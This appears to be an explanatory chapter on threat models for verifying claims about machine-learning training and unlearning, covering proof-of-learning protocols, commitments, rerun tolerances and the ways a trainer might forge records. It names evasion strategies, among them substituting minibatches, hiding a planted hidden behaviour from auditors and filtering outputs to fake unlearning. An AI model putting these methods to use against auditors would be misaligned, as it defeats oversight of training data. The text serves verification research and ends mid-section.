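# Threat models for verifying claims about model training and unlearning

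## Training, unlearning and the record a trainer keeps

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts while working through examples. The finished weights carry no label of origin. Someone who receives them cannot read off who did the adjusting, which examples went in, or whether one particular person's photograph or medical file was among them. For all of that, outsiders depend on the word of the trainer, the party that ran the training and makes claims about it. The verifier is the party that checks those claims. (Cryptographers call the trainer the prover.)

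Several kinds of people want such checks, and *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) considers two. The first is a company that discovers someone else has a copy of its model and wants to prove to a court that it made the original. The company is the trainer and the court is the verifier. The second is a company that does part of its training on rented machines run by strangers, and wants to know that the strangers did the work and did it correctly. In this case the strangers are the trainer and the company is the verifier.

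A developer can show a regulator a clean dataset and train the model on a different one, so *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) treats inspecting a dataset and verifying that a model was trained on it as separate problems.

People whose data was used in training may also have the right to have it erased. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a person the right to obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The right applies on listed grounds, such as when the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested. It also has exceptions, including legal claims and scientific research, which the Irish Data Protection Commission lists in *The right to erasure*. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) cautions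 that whether a given technical operation on a model satisfies the duty depends on the legal context. A model may have memorised its training data, so deleting the stored file can leave the information recoverable from the weights.

### One step of training

Take a trainer with 60,000 examples, one of which comes from a person who will later ask for its removal. Training starts from random weights and then repeats a single operation, a step of stochastic gradient descent. The trainer picks a minibatch, here 100 examples, measures how wrong the model is on them, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the average error smaller:

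$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_w L(w_t;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ for the size of the minibatch, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for an example with its correct answer. The loss $L$ measures error. Its gradient $\nabla_w L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move.

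An epoch is one pass through all the examples. With 60,000 examples and minibatches of 100, an epoch takes 600 steps, and ten epochs take 6,000. Each example appears once per epoch, so the person's example is used in 10 of the 6,000 steps and contributes one hundredth of the average in each.

Subtracting the example's small direct contribution afterwards would not remove its whole effect, because the gradient also depends on $w_t$. Once the example has shifted the weights, the trainer computes every later gradient at the shifted weights. The example first appears during the first epoch, so at least 5,400 later steps depend on it in some way. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this incremental nature of training as one reason deletion is hard.

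The random starting weights and the shuffling of examples come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. Many trainers use an update rule more elaborate than the formula above. The popular Adam rule, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and anyone who wants to repeat a step needs those averages as well as the weights.

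### What the record contains

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Trainers already save checkpoints in case a machine fails. A training record, also called a log, transcript or trace, contains the checkpoints and whatever else an outsider would need to recompute each checkpoint from the one before. Jia and colleagues proposed using such a record as a proof-of-learning, meaning evidence that someone did the computation behind a model.

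*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest public example, a language model of 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn released with the record of all 80,957 training steps.

| In the record | What a verifier does with it | In Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, with optimizer state | Starts a rerun from one and compares the result with the next | One every 100 steps |
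| Which examples formed each minibatch, in order | Feeds the same examples to the same step | A fixed order that follows from the seed, however many machines take part |
| The examples, or hashes (short fingerprints) of them | Confirms that the data are the ones the record names | The whole dataset, about 450 billion tokens (word fragments) |
| Settings and code | Applies the same update rule and learning rate | The full training code and recipe |
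| Seeds | Regenerates the starting weights and the shuffling | A single seed, 42 |
| Hashes of the training state | Compares results without moving whole checkpoints about | One per step |

Checkpoints take up nearly all the space. For Open-1B, each weight needs two bytes and its two running averages need four bytes each, so a checkpoint with its optimizer state takes about 16 gigabytes, and about 810 of them take about 13 terabytes. In Abdullah X's system, the entry for one small batch takes 32 bytes, which is enough for the seed, learning rate, step number and some error-checking. A separate list records which examples were in the batch. At one entry per step, the 6,000-step run would need 192 kilobytes of entries and a list of 600,000 example numbers.

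The trainer must choose how often to save checkpoints. Saving every 100 steps gives the 6,000-step run 60 checkpoints besides the starting weights, and a verifier must rerun 100 steps to test the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints. Saving every 200 steps halves the storage but doubles the computation needed for each test.

A trainer can't create this record after training. Abdullah X's method gives no guarantee for an ordinary model whose trainer never logged the batches and seeds or kept a suitable checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU will by default produce three different random sequences from the same seed, so a logged seed is of little use unless the record also identifies the generator.

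### Why a rerun does not quite match

Even with a complete and honest record, a verifier who repeats a step on a graphics processor (GPU) may get slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from left to right, because each small number is rounded away, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware and software. One device will typically repeat its own result, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different types of GPU may use different routines for the same multiplication. The differences start in the last digits and can grow. Summers and Dinneen, reviewed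 in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. A verifier therefore reruns short stretches from saved checkpoints instead of the whole run, and accepts a small gap between the saved and recomputed weights. The gap that honest recomputation leaves is the reproduction error, and the largest gap the verifier will accept is the tolerance, written ε. Gensyn removed the error altogether by forcing every chip to add in one fixed order, which takes about five times the computing resources of ordinary optimised software.

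### Exact and approximate unlearning

When the person in the example asks for their data to be removed, the straightforward response is to discard the model and train a new one on the other 59,999 examples. Unlearning means getting a model to the state it would have had without certain data, and researchers judge every other unlearning method against retraining.

Since training is random, even two honest runs on the same data end in different weights. The definition therefore compares distributions, meaning the whole range of models that a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put it as follows. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $R$ what remains. Write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ for a model trained from scratch on $R$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution of each. Unlearning is exact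 if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a chosen amount $\tau$, on some chosen measure of distance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

In practice, exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model without the data. Approximate unlearning means altering the existing weights until the model resembles a retrained one, either in its weights or in its behaviour. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by this distinction. A popular approximate method, gradient ascent, runs the step formula on the unwanted examples with a plus sign in place of the minus, which raises the loss on them. Another, amnesiac machine learning, logs the change that each batch made and later subtracts the relevant changes from the final weights. In the running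 example, that would take 10 subtractions instead of 6,000 steps. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) objects to this method because the steps in between still used gradients that the deleted example had influenced.

Yoon and colleagues complain, with some justification, that "unlearning" is now used for many other things. For example, a chatbot trained to answer "I don't know" about a novelist has learned a new behavior, and nobody has compared it with a model trained without the novels.

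"Retrained without the data" is also ambiguous. The trainer can leave an empty place in each of the 10 affected minibatches, or reshuffle the remaining 59,999 examples into new minibatches. Both are honest retraining, but they give different weights. Abdullah X ran both on a language model with 160 million weights, for four deletion requests, and the results differed every time. A trainer who claims to have retrained should therefore say which procedure they followed.

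The objection to exact unlearning is that it takes too much computing. Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, though ordinary software would have needed perhaps a fifth of that. A company could repeat the training once, but hardly for every person who asks to have their data removed, and Open-1B is a small model. Restarting from a saved checkpoint doesn't help much when the data are scattered through the run. In the 6,000-step run, the last checkpoint free of the person's example lies within the first 600 steps, so restarting there saves at most a tenth of the work, and about a twentieth on average.

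The standard way to reduce retraining is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The trainer divides the data into shards, trains a model on each in isolation, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. With 20 shards of 3,000 examples each, the running example would need 300 steps of retraining instead of 6,000. Slicing reduces retraining further. The trainer trains on each shard by adding one slice at a time, saves a checkpoint before each new slice, and restarts from the last checkpoint that precedes the deleted example.

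The measured savings are well below that twentyfold figure, partly because multiple requests tend to affect multiple shards. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues sped up retraining by a factor of 4.63 for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 for 18 requests on images of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speedup was only 1.36 for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because each small model had seen too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

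*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes SISA's overhead as prohibitive for large language models, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says the same of partial retraining in general. *SoK* (2026) reports that approximate methods have become the norm for these models, though they give weaker guarantees that the data's influence is gone.

### Completeness, soundness and commitments

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest service provider. A verifier cannot assume this, so it needs a test that is both complete, meaning that a true claim passes with high probability, and sound, meaning that a false claim fails with high probability. (Jia and colleagues call the corresponding goals correctness and security.) Achieving only one is trivial, since a verifier could accept every claim for perfect completeness or reject every claim for perfect soundness. The two goals conflict when the verifier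 decides how much tolerance to allow for rounding differences on GPUs. If the tolerance is too small, honest trainers fail because they own different chips, and if it is too large, a false record may pass.

Soundness also depends on when the trainer had to commit to its data or settings. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes them, so that nobody can change them later without being detected. Trainers usually compute it with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Altering one example in the file gives a completely different value, and finding a second file with the same value should be infeasible. The trainer publishes the value and keeps the file. In a dispute, the trainer gives the file to the verifier, who recomputes the value and compares it with the published one.

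For private data, Jia and colleagues have the trainer publish hashes of its minibatches along with the record and reveal the examples only when the verifier asks for them. Without the hashes, a dishonest trainer could publish a plausible series of checkpoints first and look for data to fit them afterwards. The trainer also signs and timestamps the record, so that a thief cannot copy it and claim to have published first.

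A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since it was published, not that the trainer used them. Suppose the trainer of the 6,000-step model publishes hashes of the examples, the minibatch order and the settings before the first step. It can still train on something else, but it can no longer change its account of which examples belonged in which step. If it publishes the hashes only after the deletion request arrives, it may be committing to a record it has already altered.

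## Stating the claim and naming who might lie

Suppose the trainer of the 6,000-step model hands a verifier a complete training record. The trainer could be using it to back any of these claims:

- The computation claim: "I did this computation."
- The data claim: "I used these data and no others."
- The deletion claim: "This model no longer depends on that example."

A company that finds a stolen copy of its model needs to prove the computation claim. A regulator who bans some kind of training data cares about the data claim, and a person who has asked for erasure cares about the deletion claim. A trainer can prove one of these claims and still be lying about another.

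### Proving one claim while lying about another

A trainer can do all the work and still lie about the data. Each step of the run averages over 100 examples. If a different 100 would have moved the weights by almost the same amount, the trainer can record those instead, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The computation claim is true, because the trainer did compute 6,000 steps, but the data claim is false.

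The starting weights leave another gap. Jia and colleagues note that most trainers start from a model that already works well on other data, not from random weights. They can run 6,000 honest steps on the declared data and still end with a model that also depends on all the data the earlier model was trained on. Jia and colleagues therefore ask for a separate proof for the starting weights, another for the weights before those, and so on back to a random start.

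In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. They point out that any valid proof-of-training-data also works as a proof-of-learning.

The data claim can be false in two ways. The trainer may have added data that the list omits, such as questions from a test on which it wants a good score, or skipped data that the list includes, such as examples meant to make the model safer. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore lets a verifier ask separately whether the trainer used an example and whether the trainer left it out.

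Proof that the trainer used only the other 59,999 examples doesn't establish the deletion claim if somebody else contributed the same example. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lend identical bricks and the builder uses one of them. When the owner of the used brick asks for it back, the builder could hand over the other one and leave the castle alone. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats duplicates as a real danger when several people contribute private data, because no contributor can see what the others have put in. The trainer may honestly retrain without one person's file and still get a model that reflects what was in it.

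The size of the difference between the claimed dataset and the true one also matters. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few examples, so they concentrate on catching large ones. A regulator looking for a big collection of cyberattack code can accept this limit, but the person in the running example can't, because the request concerns one example in 60,000.

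A verifier who sees only the model's answers has even less evidence. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) questions the common assumption that a model must have changed internally if its outputs suggest unlearning. A provider can get similar outputs by putting a filter in front of the old model.

Proofs with similar names can support different claims. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a "zero-knowledge proof of training", a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a certain statement is true. It proves that weights the trainer has committed to reach a certain loss on test sequences chosen by the auditor. An earlier system by Garg and colleagues, also called a proof of training, proves that the weights came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. Someone who stole a model could produce the newer proof without knowing how the model was trained.

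*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that governments could use to monitor large training runs. Shavit warns that a company's published records cannot prove that it trained no other models, so the design also has the chips log their activity.

To be checkable, a claim must specify exactly which model, data and training procedure it covers. For the running example, the claim might be: "The weights with this hash came from 6,000 training steps, with these settings, on the 59,999 examples with that hash, using seed 42 to set both the starting weights and the order of the examples." Omitting any of these details gives the trainer a way to cheat. Without the hash of the final weights, for instance, a company could train two models, submit the record of the clean one and sell the other.

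### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model describes the liar a check is supposed to catch. It specifies the liar's aim, knowledge, computing budget, and control over the data and settings, as well as when any commitment is made and what the verifier can access. A check that stops a thief may do nothing against a government, so calling a record "proof" means little without a threat model.

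Which lies are worth guarding against depends on what the liar wants. Wang and colleagues assume that a trainer wants a good model and has no reason to damage it, so it will be tempted to keep data it should have deleted only where they improve the model. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who breaks the rules only if it can still appear to obey them. This assumption suits companies that face fines and states that want a treaty to survive. Shavit cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, mainly consider a worker who cheats when cheating is profitable. Neither of the last two assumptions covers a saboteur who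 doesn't mind losing money or getting caught.

On computing budget the disagreement is sharp. Jia and colleagues count a strategy as dishonest only if it takes less computation than the honest trainer spent, and the guarantee they aim for is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{A}}] \geq \mathbb{E}[C_{\mathcal{T}}]$$

where $C_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the cost of honest training, $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the cost of any way of cheating, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. If this holds, a thief or a lazy worker saves nothing by cheating. It does not deter someone with a secret to keep. For Open-1B, with its 32,000 GPU-hours of training, a false record that took 40,000 would satisfy the inequality, and a company with a forbidden dataset to hide might think that a fair price. Shavit's adversary may be willing to pay double the cost of the original run, and Choi and colleagues set no limit short of what is computationally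 feasible.

A cheater's knowledge can range from the finished weights and the dataset to the complete record, and it also includes knowledge of the check. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity, because a trainer who must commit to a record without knowing the tests may not dare to falsify it. Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which the verifier picks out suspicious steps by a fixed public rule and cheaters can design records to evade it. Secret tests seem a reasonable deterrent for an international inspector, but a court would have trouble relying on a test that the accused may not examine.

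A trainer's control over training is separate from the trainer's knowledge. A trainer who picks the starting weights can trivially fake a record by declaring that training began at the final weights. A trainer who picks the minibatches can search for ones that help fake the record, and larger minibatches make the search easier, according to Thudi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues stress that cryptography alone does not prevent this. A proof that the trainer computed every step correctly on the stated minibatches does not rule out that the trainer chose those minibatches to imitate the deleted data.

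Commitments take this control away if they are made early enough. Jia and colleagues timestamp the record after training, which is early enough to guard against a later thief. For a trainer who might falsify its own record, Shavit proposes a commitment to the data and settings at the start of the run, before the trainer can know what weights will result. Zhao and colleagues derive the seed from the worker's identity and the latest block of a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers), so that nobody can prepare a run in advance. *OVIG* (2026), which covers companies that hire others to fine-tune their models, has the model's owner publish the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training procedure and the details needed for a rerun before the hired provider begins. Shavit concedes that early commitment is limited in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from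 the results of its own actions, because the data do not exist until the run is under way.

The last element is what the verifier can see. In the survey by Xue and colleagues, an auditor may have the final weights, the training logs or only the model's answers to queries. The provider controls the whole training process and can alter the logs or fine-tune the final model to pass the audit. Choi and colleagues let the verifier see everything, including private data, and trust it to keep that data secret. Liu and Sharma offer both of their queries if the trainer discloses the training data. If the trainer releases only the weights, they promise protection only against undeclared additions.

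### Six adversaries compared

The works in the table all have a verifier examine some form of training record, but hardly any two assume the same liar.

| Work | The liar and the aim | Computing budget | Knowledge and control | Commitments | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A thief who claims to have trained the model, or a hired worker who skips the work | Less than honest training | Final weights, data and settings, but not the seeds, starting weights, data order or hardware noise | The honest trainer signs and timestamps the record after training | The record, and the data on request |
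| Thudi and colleagues | The model's owner, who wants to claim a deletion without changing the model | No stated limit | Every checkpoint, minibatch and setting | None | A new record that omits the deleted example |
| Shavit | A company or state hiding a run that breaks the rules | More than the original run if necessary | The true record | Chips log hashes of the weights at random moments; the trainer may also commit to data and settings at the start | Hashes from inspected chips and hashes of the record, with the contents open only to programs on a cluster that both sides trust |
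| Choi and colleagues | A trainer hiding forbidden data | Any feasible computation | The true record | The trainer commits to a seed that determines the starting weights and data order | The whole record, data and weights included |
| Zhao and colleagues | A worker who wants the reward without the work | Whatever pays | Data, seed and finished model, but not the course of its training; also another model trained earlier from a different seed | The system sets the seed before training; the worker posts hashes of all checkpoints before the verifier picks any | The hashes, then the checkpoints it picks |
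| Liu and Sharma | A malicious trainer who wants a valid certificate with false contents | Anything short of breaking the cryptography | Script, data, memory and storage, in league with the program that writes the certificate | A signed entry at every step | Starting state, certificate and final weights; the data if the trainer discloses them |

Shavit says that verifying a training record is strictly harder than proof-of-learning, because the adversary knows more and has more resources. Choi and colleagues assume almost the same adversary but need to verify only the training data, while Shavit also wants to verify the training settings.

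Liu and Sharma consider what looks like the most formidable adversary, one who fully controls the training software. However, their practical system also depends on a small disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the entries. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code or alter it undetected. They acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption, and a buyer of the certificate should treat it as part of the threat model.

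Zhao and colleagues' attacker is in between. Someone who knows the seed can regenerate the starting weights and the data order, but still has to run the training to get the checkpoints. Knowing the seed therefore helps much less than having the record, at least for someone who cheats to save computation.

### The thief and the owner

Thudi and colleagues describe, as a strawman, a proof-of-unlearning that uses a proof-of-learning to verify exact unlearning, which means retraining. The trainer would submit a record of the new run, in which the deleted example never appears, and the verifier would rerun some of it. If the checkpoints matched, the trainer would be taken to have retrained. Thudi and colleagues object that the verifier tests only whether each step is plausible, meaning that a rerun from one checkpoint lands within the tolerance of the next. That test is strong against a thief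 but may be weak against the model's owner.

A thief who claims to have trained the 6,000-step model has only its final weights, while the honest trainer saved the starting weights and then a checkpoint every 100 steps, 61 in all. Jia and colleagues consider four ways the thief could produce a training record: recreate the trainer's own record, find a different valid one, invent an invalid one that passes anyway, or alter the stolen model slightly and build a record for the altered version. Training forwards from a new random start doesn't lead to the stolen weights, because small differences accumulate and the run ends somewhere else. Working backwards from the stolen weights takes at least as much computation as training, by Jia and colleagues' analysis. A thief might fake one step, but needs a whole chain of steps that ends at exactly the stolen weights. So a plausible record is good evidence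 that the person who presents it did the training.

Suppose the owner receives the deletion request and decides not to retrain. The owner already has all 61 checkpoints, and they form a valid chain because they come from a real run. The person's example appears in 10 of the 6,000 steps, once per epoch, and each of those steps falls in a different stretch between checkpoints. The owner leaves every checkpoint unchanged and looks for 10 substitute minibatches without the example that give nearly the same updates. The other 50 stretches need no changes, and a verifier who reruns one of them will get a match because the owner did train as the record describes. If the 10 substitutes are close enough, the whole record passes, and the owner presents the old model as a retrained one.

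Thudi and colleagues return to the Lego castle to explain the difference. They compare the record to an album of photographs taken while the castle was being built. Someone who steals the finished castle will find it hard to produce such an album without building a castle. The builder already has the album and only needs to alter a few photographs to make it look as if a certain friend's bricks were never there.

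They call this adversary white-box. A white-box trainer ran the training and so knows every checkpoint, minibatch, setting and seed.

Thudi and colleagues do not claim to have broken proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues designed to guard against theft. Thudi and colleagues also acknowledge that a record that fools one checking procedure may fail another. It is undisputed that a model's owner has a head start over a thief in forging a record, but researchers disagree about how easy forging is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) treats it as a serious threat but cites other researchers who found it difficult and detectable.

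### Outsiders and insiders

Outsourced training shows that this difference is not between proofs of training and proofs of unlearning, although Thudi and colleagues present it that way. In their account, the adversary is a thief for proofs of training and the owner for proofs of unlearning.

Jia and colleagues wanted their proof to work for both theft and rented machines, and they state one set of assumptions for both. One assumption is that the adversary does not know the seeds, the starting weights or the order of the data. That is reasonable for a thief, but a worker who ran all or part of the training knows all three.

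How much this helps the worker depends on the lie. A worker who skipped the training has no true record to edit, but in one way has an easier task than the thief. The owner does not know what the finished weights should be, so any weights that pass will do. Zhao and colleagues include this in their threat model by letting the attacker submit an invalid record for any model, correct or incorrect. A worker who did all the training but added extra examples, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, is in the same position as the owner who pretends to have deleted something. This worker has a complete, true record and needs to change only the steps that would reveal the extra examples. Here the proof-of-learning faces a white-box trainer even though nobody has asked for a deletion.

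An outsider, meaning a party that did not train the model, can also make a false unlearning claim. A company might buy a finished model, receive only the weights, and then be asked to remove someone's data. To pretend that it had retrained, it would need a full training record ending in the weights it bought, and it would be no better able to produce one than someone who had stolen the weights. In practice, the party that receives a deletion request usually trained the model, which is why the party that might lie about unlearning is so often an insider.

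What matters, then, is whether the liar holds the true record. Write $w_T$ for the final weights, $D$ for the data, $M$ for the settings without the seeds, $P$ for the true record and $P'$ for a false one. An outsider and an insider have to carry out different computations:

$$\text{outsider: } (w_T, D, M) \longmapsto P' \qquad\qquad \text{insider: } (w_T, D, M, P) \longmapsto P'$$

The insider's task is never harder than that of an attacker without $P$, since the insider can ignore $P$. It is often far easier, because $P'$ may differ from $P$ in only a few entries. Shavit and Choi et al. both write their definitions in the insider form, with the true record as an input to the attack, though neither work is about unlearning.

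An insider still needs the freedom to rewrite the record, and outsourced training and deletion do tend to differ in how much freedom they allow. A company that hires a worker can fix the starting weights and the minibatch for every step before the work begins, as in *OVIG*. The worker then cannot search for substitutes, because only one minibatch is acceptable at each step, and a lie can go undetected only if its effect on the weights is within the tolerance. Someone who asks for a deletion cannot set these terms, because the run finished before the request. The trainer chose the seed, the order and the size of the minibatches, and may have committed to none of them.

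The trainer could, however, be required to order the remaining 59,999 examples using a seed that nobody could have known before the request. Because the old checkpoints came from a different order, the trainer would have to find substitutes that fit the new order at nearly all 6,000 steps, with no choice about which examples to use. Wang and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which publicly verifiable randomness determines the minibatches instead of the trainer. Choi and colleagues say that fixing the data order in advance also rules out the forged records that other researchers had produced for small neural networks. A trainer bound in this way has the same inside knowledge as before but can do less with it.

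### Liars other than the trainer

Parties other than the trainer also have something to gain. In the blockchain market Zhao and colleagues consider, whoever sets a training task may already have the finished model and use it to collect the reward. Verifiers in this market may also be lazy and approve a record without looking at it, or malicious and check it but report a false result. Most other designs assume the verifier reports truthfully, though some treat it as a privacy risk. The auditor in *zkLLMPoT*, for example, follows the procedure and reports the correct verdict, but may try to work out the trainer's weights or private data from the messages they exchange.

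People who contribute data can lie as well. Wang and colleagues describe how a trainer may secretly keep useful data after a deletion request, and how a data owner may submit altered data or request deletions to make the model worse. Such a data owner might be a rival company or a contributor with a grudge. Wang and colleagues conclude that contributions and deletions both need checking.

In this system, each data owner's dataset has its own commitment, and a deletion request must identify particular items in it. This stops a requester from having somebody else's data removed. The trainer publishes a commitment to the list of deletions, and the data owner checks and signs it, so neither can later claim that the request covered something different.

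These measures do little about altered data, because a commitment locks in bad data as firmly as good data. They also can't distinguish malicious deletion requests from sincere ones, which look the same. A contributor who supplied the only good examples of some rare case can weaken the model by withdrawing them. Requests can also do damage through the retraining they cause. If the trainer has split the 60,000 examples into 20 shards to reduce the retraining each deletion requires, 20 requests that each hit a different shard will still force it to repeat all 6,000 steps.

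## Checking that training took place by rerunning steps

The computation claim ("I did this computation") has the most obvious test of the trainer's three claims. A verifier can redo some of the computation and check whether the result matches. Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a full protocol in 2021, and most later schemes for examining training records build on that protocol or try to fix it.

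### The protocol

The trainer keeps the usual training record, saving a checkpoint every $k$ steps, and encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it. The checkpoint interval $k$ is 100 in the 6,000-step run.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. A trainer who began from an existing model must also supply that model's record, while weights claimed to be random must pass a statistical test. The usual recipes draw each layer's weights from a known distribution, such as a bell curve of a certain width centred on zero. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives the probability (the p-value) that numbers drawn from that distribution would fit it at least as badly as the trainer's weights do. If any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, 1% in the experiments, the verifier rejects the starting weights. The recipe must come from a public list so that trainers can't invent one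 to suit weights they already have.

This test detects even a little training. Of two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven training steps and ResNet-50 after an average of one, when both were still barely better than guessing. The test can also fail honest trainers. If each layer of an honestly initialized 20-layer network has a 1% chance of failing, about 18% of such networks will fail in at least one layer. Jia and colleagues advise correcting for the number of tests only when the layers' starting weights depend on one another, but a verifier who cares about completeness should correct for it even when they are independent.

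The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. Each such movement is an update, and the verifier picks the $Q$ largest in every epoch. For each one it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the examples against their hashes, repeats the $k$ steps, and compares its own result $w'_{t+k}$ with the saved weights:

$$\lVert w'_{t+k} - w_{t+k} \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

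The double bars stand for a distance, here the ordinary straight-line one. A single failure sinks the record.

Each epoch of the running example has six stretches between checkpoints, so with $Q = 1$ the verifier reruns ten stretches, or 1,000 of the 6,000 steps. In general, it repeats a share $Qk/S$ of the training, where $S$ is the number of steps in an epoch. This limits how far the trainer can reduce storage by saving fewer checkpoints. With only one checkpoint per epoch, $k = S$, and checking even one stretch per epoch means repeating the entire run.

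The verifier also gets to see a surprising amount of the data. Each epoch shuffles the examples afresh, so over $E$ epochs the expected share it needs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

In the running example, the verifier reruns only a sixth of the steps but sees 84% of the 60,000 examples. This is a serious privacy problem if the examples are medical files. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two sides could compute on encrypted data instead, though this would take more computing.

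Checking the largest updates is more likely to expose a forgery than checking a random selection. Honest updates tend to be small, because a trainer who takes big steps overshoots, while a forger's shortcuts tend to leave a jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues tried this on a record spliced together from two unrelated runs. The jump at the splice was far bigger than any honest update, so checking the largest update in each epoch would have found it. The same number of random checks would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

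### What the first experiments measured

To choose ε, the verifier needs some idea of what counts as far apart. Jia and colleagues train two models with the same architecture and data but different random starts and data orders, and call the distance between their final weights the reference distance:

$$d_{\text{ref}} = \lVert w_T^{(1)} - w_T^{(2)} \rVert$$

They then divide the largest reproduction error anywhere in a run by the reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$. A result near 0 means that reruns reproduce the saved checkpoints almost exactly, while a result near 1 means that a rerun can be about as far from its checkpoint as an unrelated model would be. The tolerance has to lie between the largest reproduction error in an honest run and $d_{\text{ref}}$.

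The experiments were small even for 2021. ResNet-20 learned to sort 50,000 tiny images into 10 classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and ResNet-50 learned to sort another 50,000 into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Each model trained for 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). The reference distance was about 71 for ResNet-20 and 58 for ResNet-50.

For ResNet-20, rerunning one step at a time gave a normalised error of 0.001, but rerunning all 78,000 steps in one go, from the same start and with the same data order, gave 0.955. An honest repetition of the whole training therefore ended nearly as far from the original as a model someone else had trained independently. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced the error of the full rerun only to 0.569, slowed the training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help ResNet-50 at all.

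Jia and colleagues explain this by treating the hardware noise at each step as an independent random nudge. The uncertainty then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of paths the training might take grows exponentially. Restarting from a saved checkpoint discards the accumulated noise. Even with one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below that of a full rerun, so trainers who already save once per epoch need no extra storage. A ResNet-20 checkpoint takes about 1.1 megabytes, since the model has about 270,000 weights at four bytes each. Saving once per epoch takes about 216 megabytes, while saving at every step would take about 84 gigabytes.

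### Why forgery was supposed to cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues call a false record a spoof, and they name the thief's four options. In retraining-based spoofing, the thief recreates the trainer's own record. In stochastic spoofing, the thief finds a different record that is valid at every step. In structurally correct spoofing, the thief invents an invalid record that passes the check. In distillation-based spoofing, the thief alters the model and builds a record for the altered version.

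They rule out exact recreation because the noise makes the chance of following the same path negligible. For the rest, a forger who holds only the final weights could try to work backwards from them. Undoing one step means finding earlier weights $w_{t-1}$ that satisfy

$$w_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(w_{t-1}) = w_t$$

The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, and there is no known formula for finding them in a deep network. The forger has to guess, test the guess and try again, and each test takes at least as much computation as one step of honest training. In the experiments, this process took at least ten times as much, and the supposed starting weights it produced failed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The forger also can't steer a new run forwards to the stolen weights, because any rule that did so would have to refer to those weights, which would reveal the forgery.

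This argument is reasonable, but Jia and colleagues state it only as a conjecture, and it covers only forgers who invert the training with numerical equation-solvers. It does not cover invalid records that are good enough to pass the protocol's check. Later researchers produced such records with a fraction of the computation that training requires.

### A known bound on honest error

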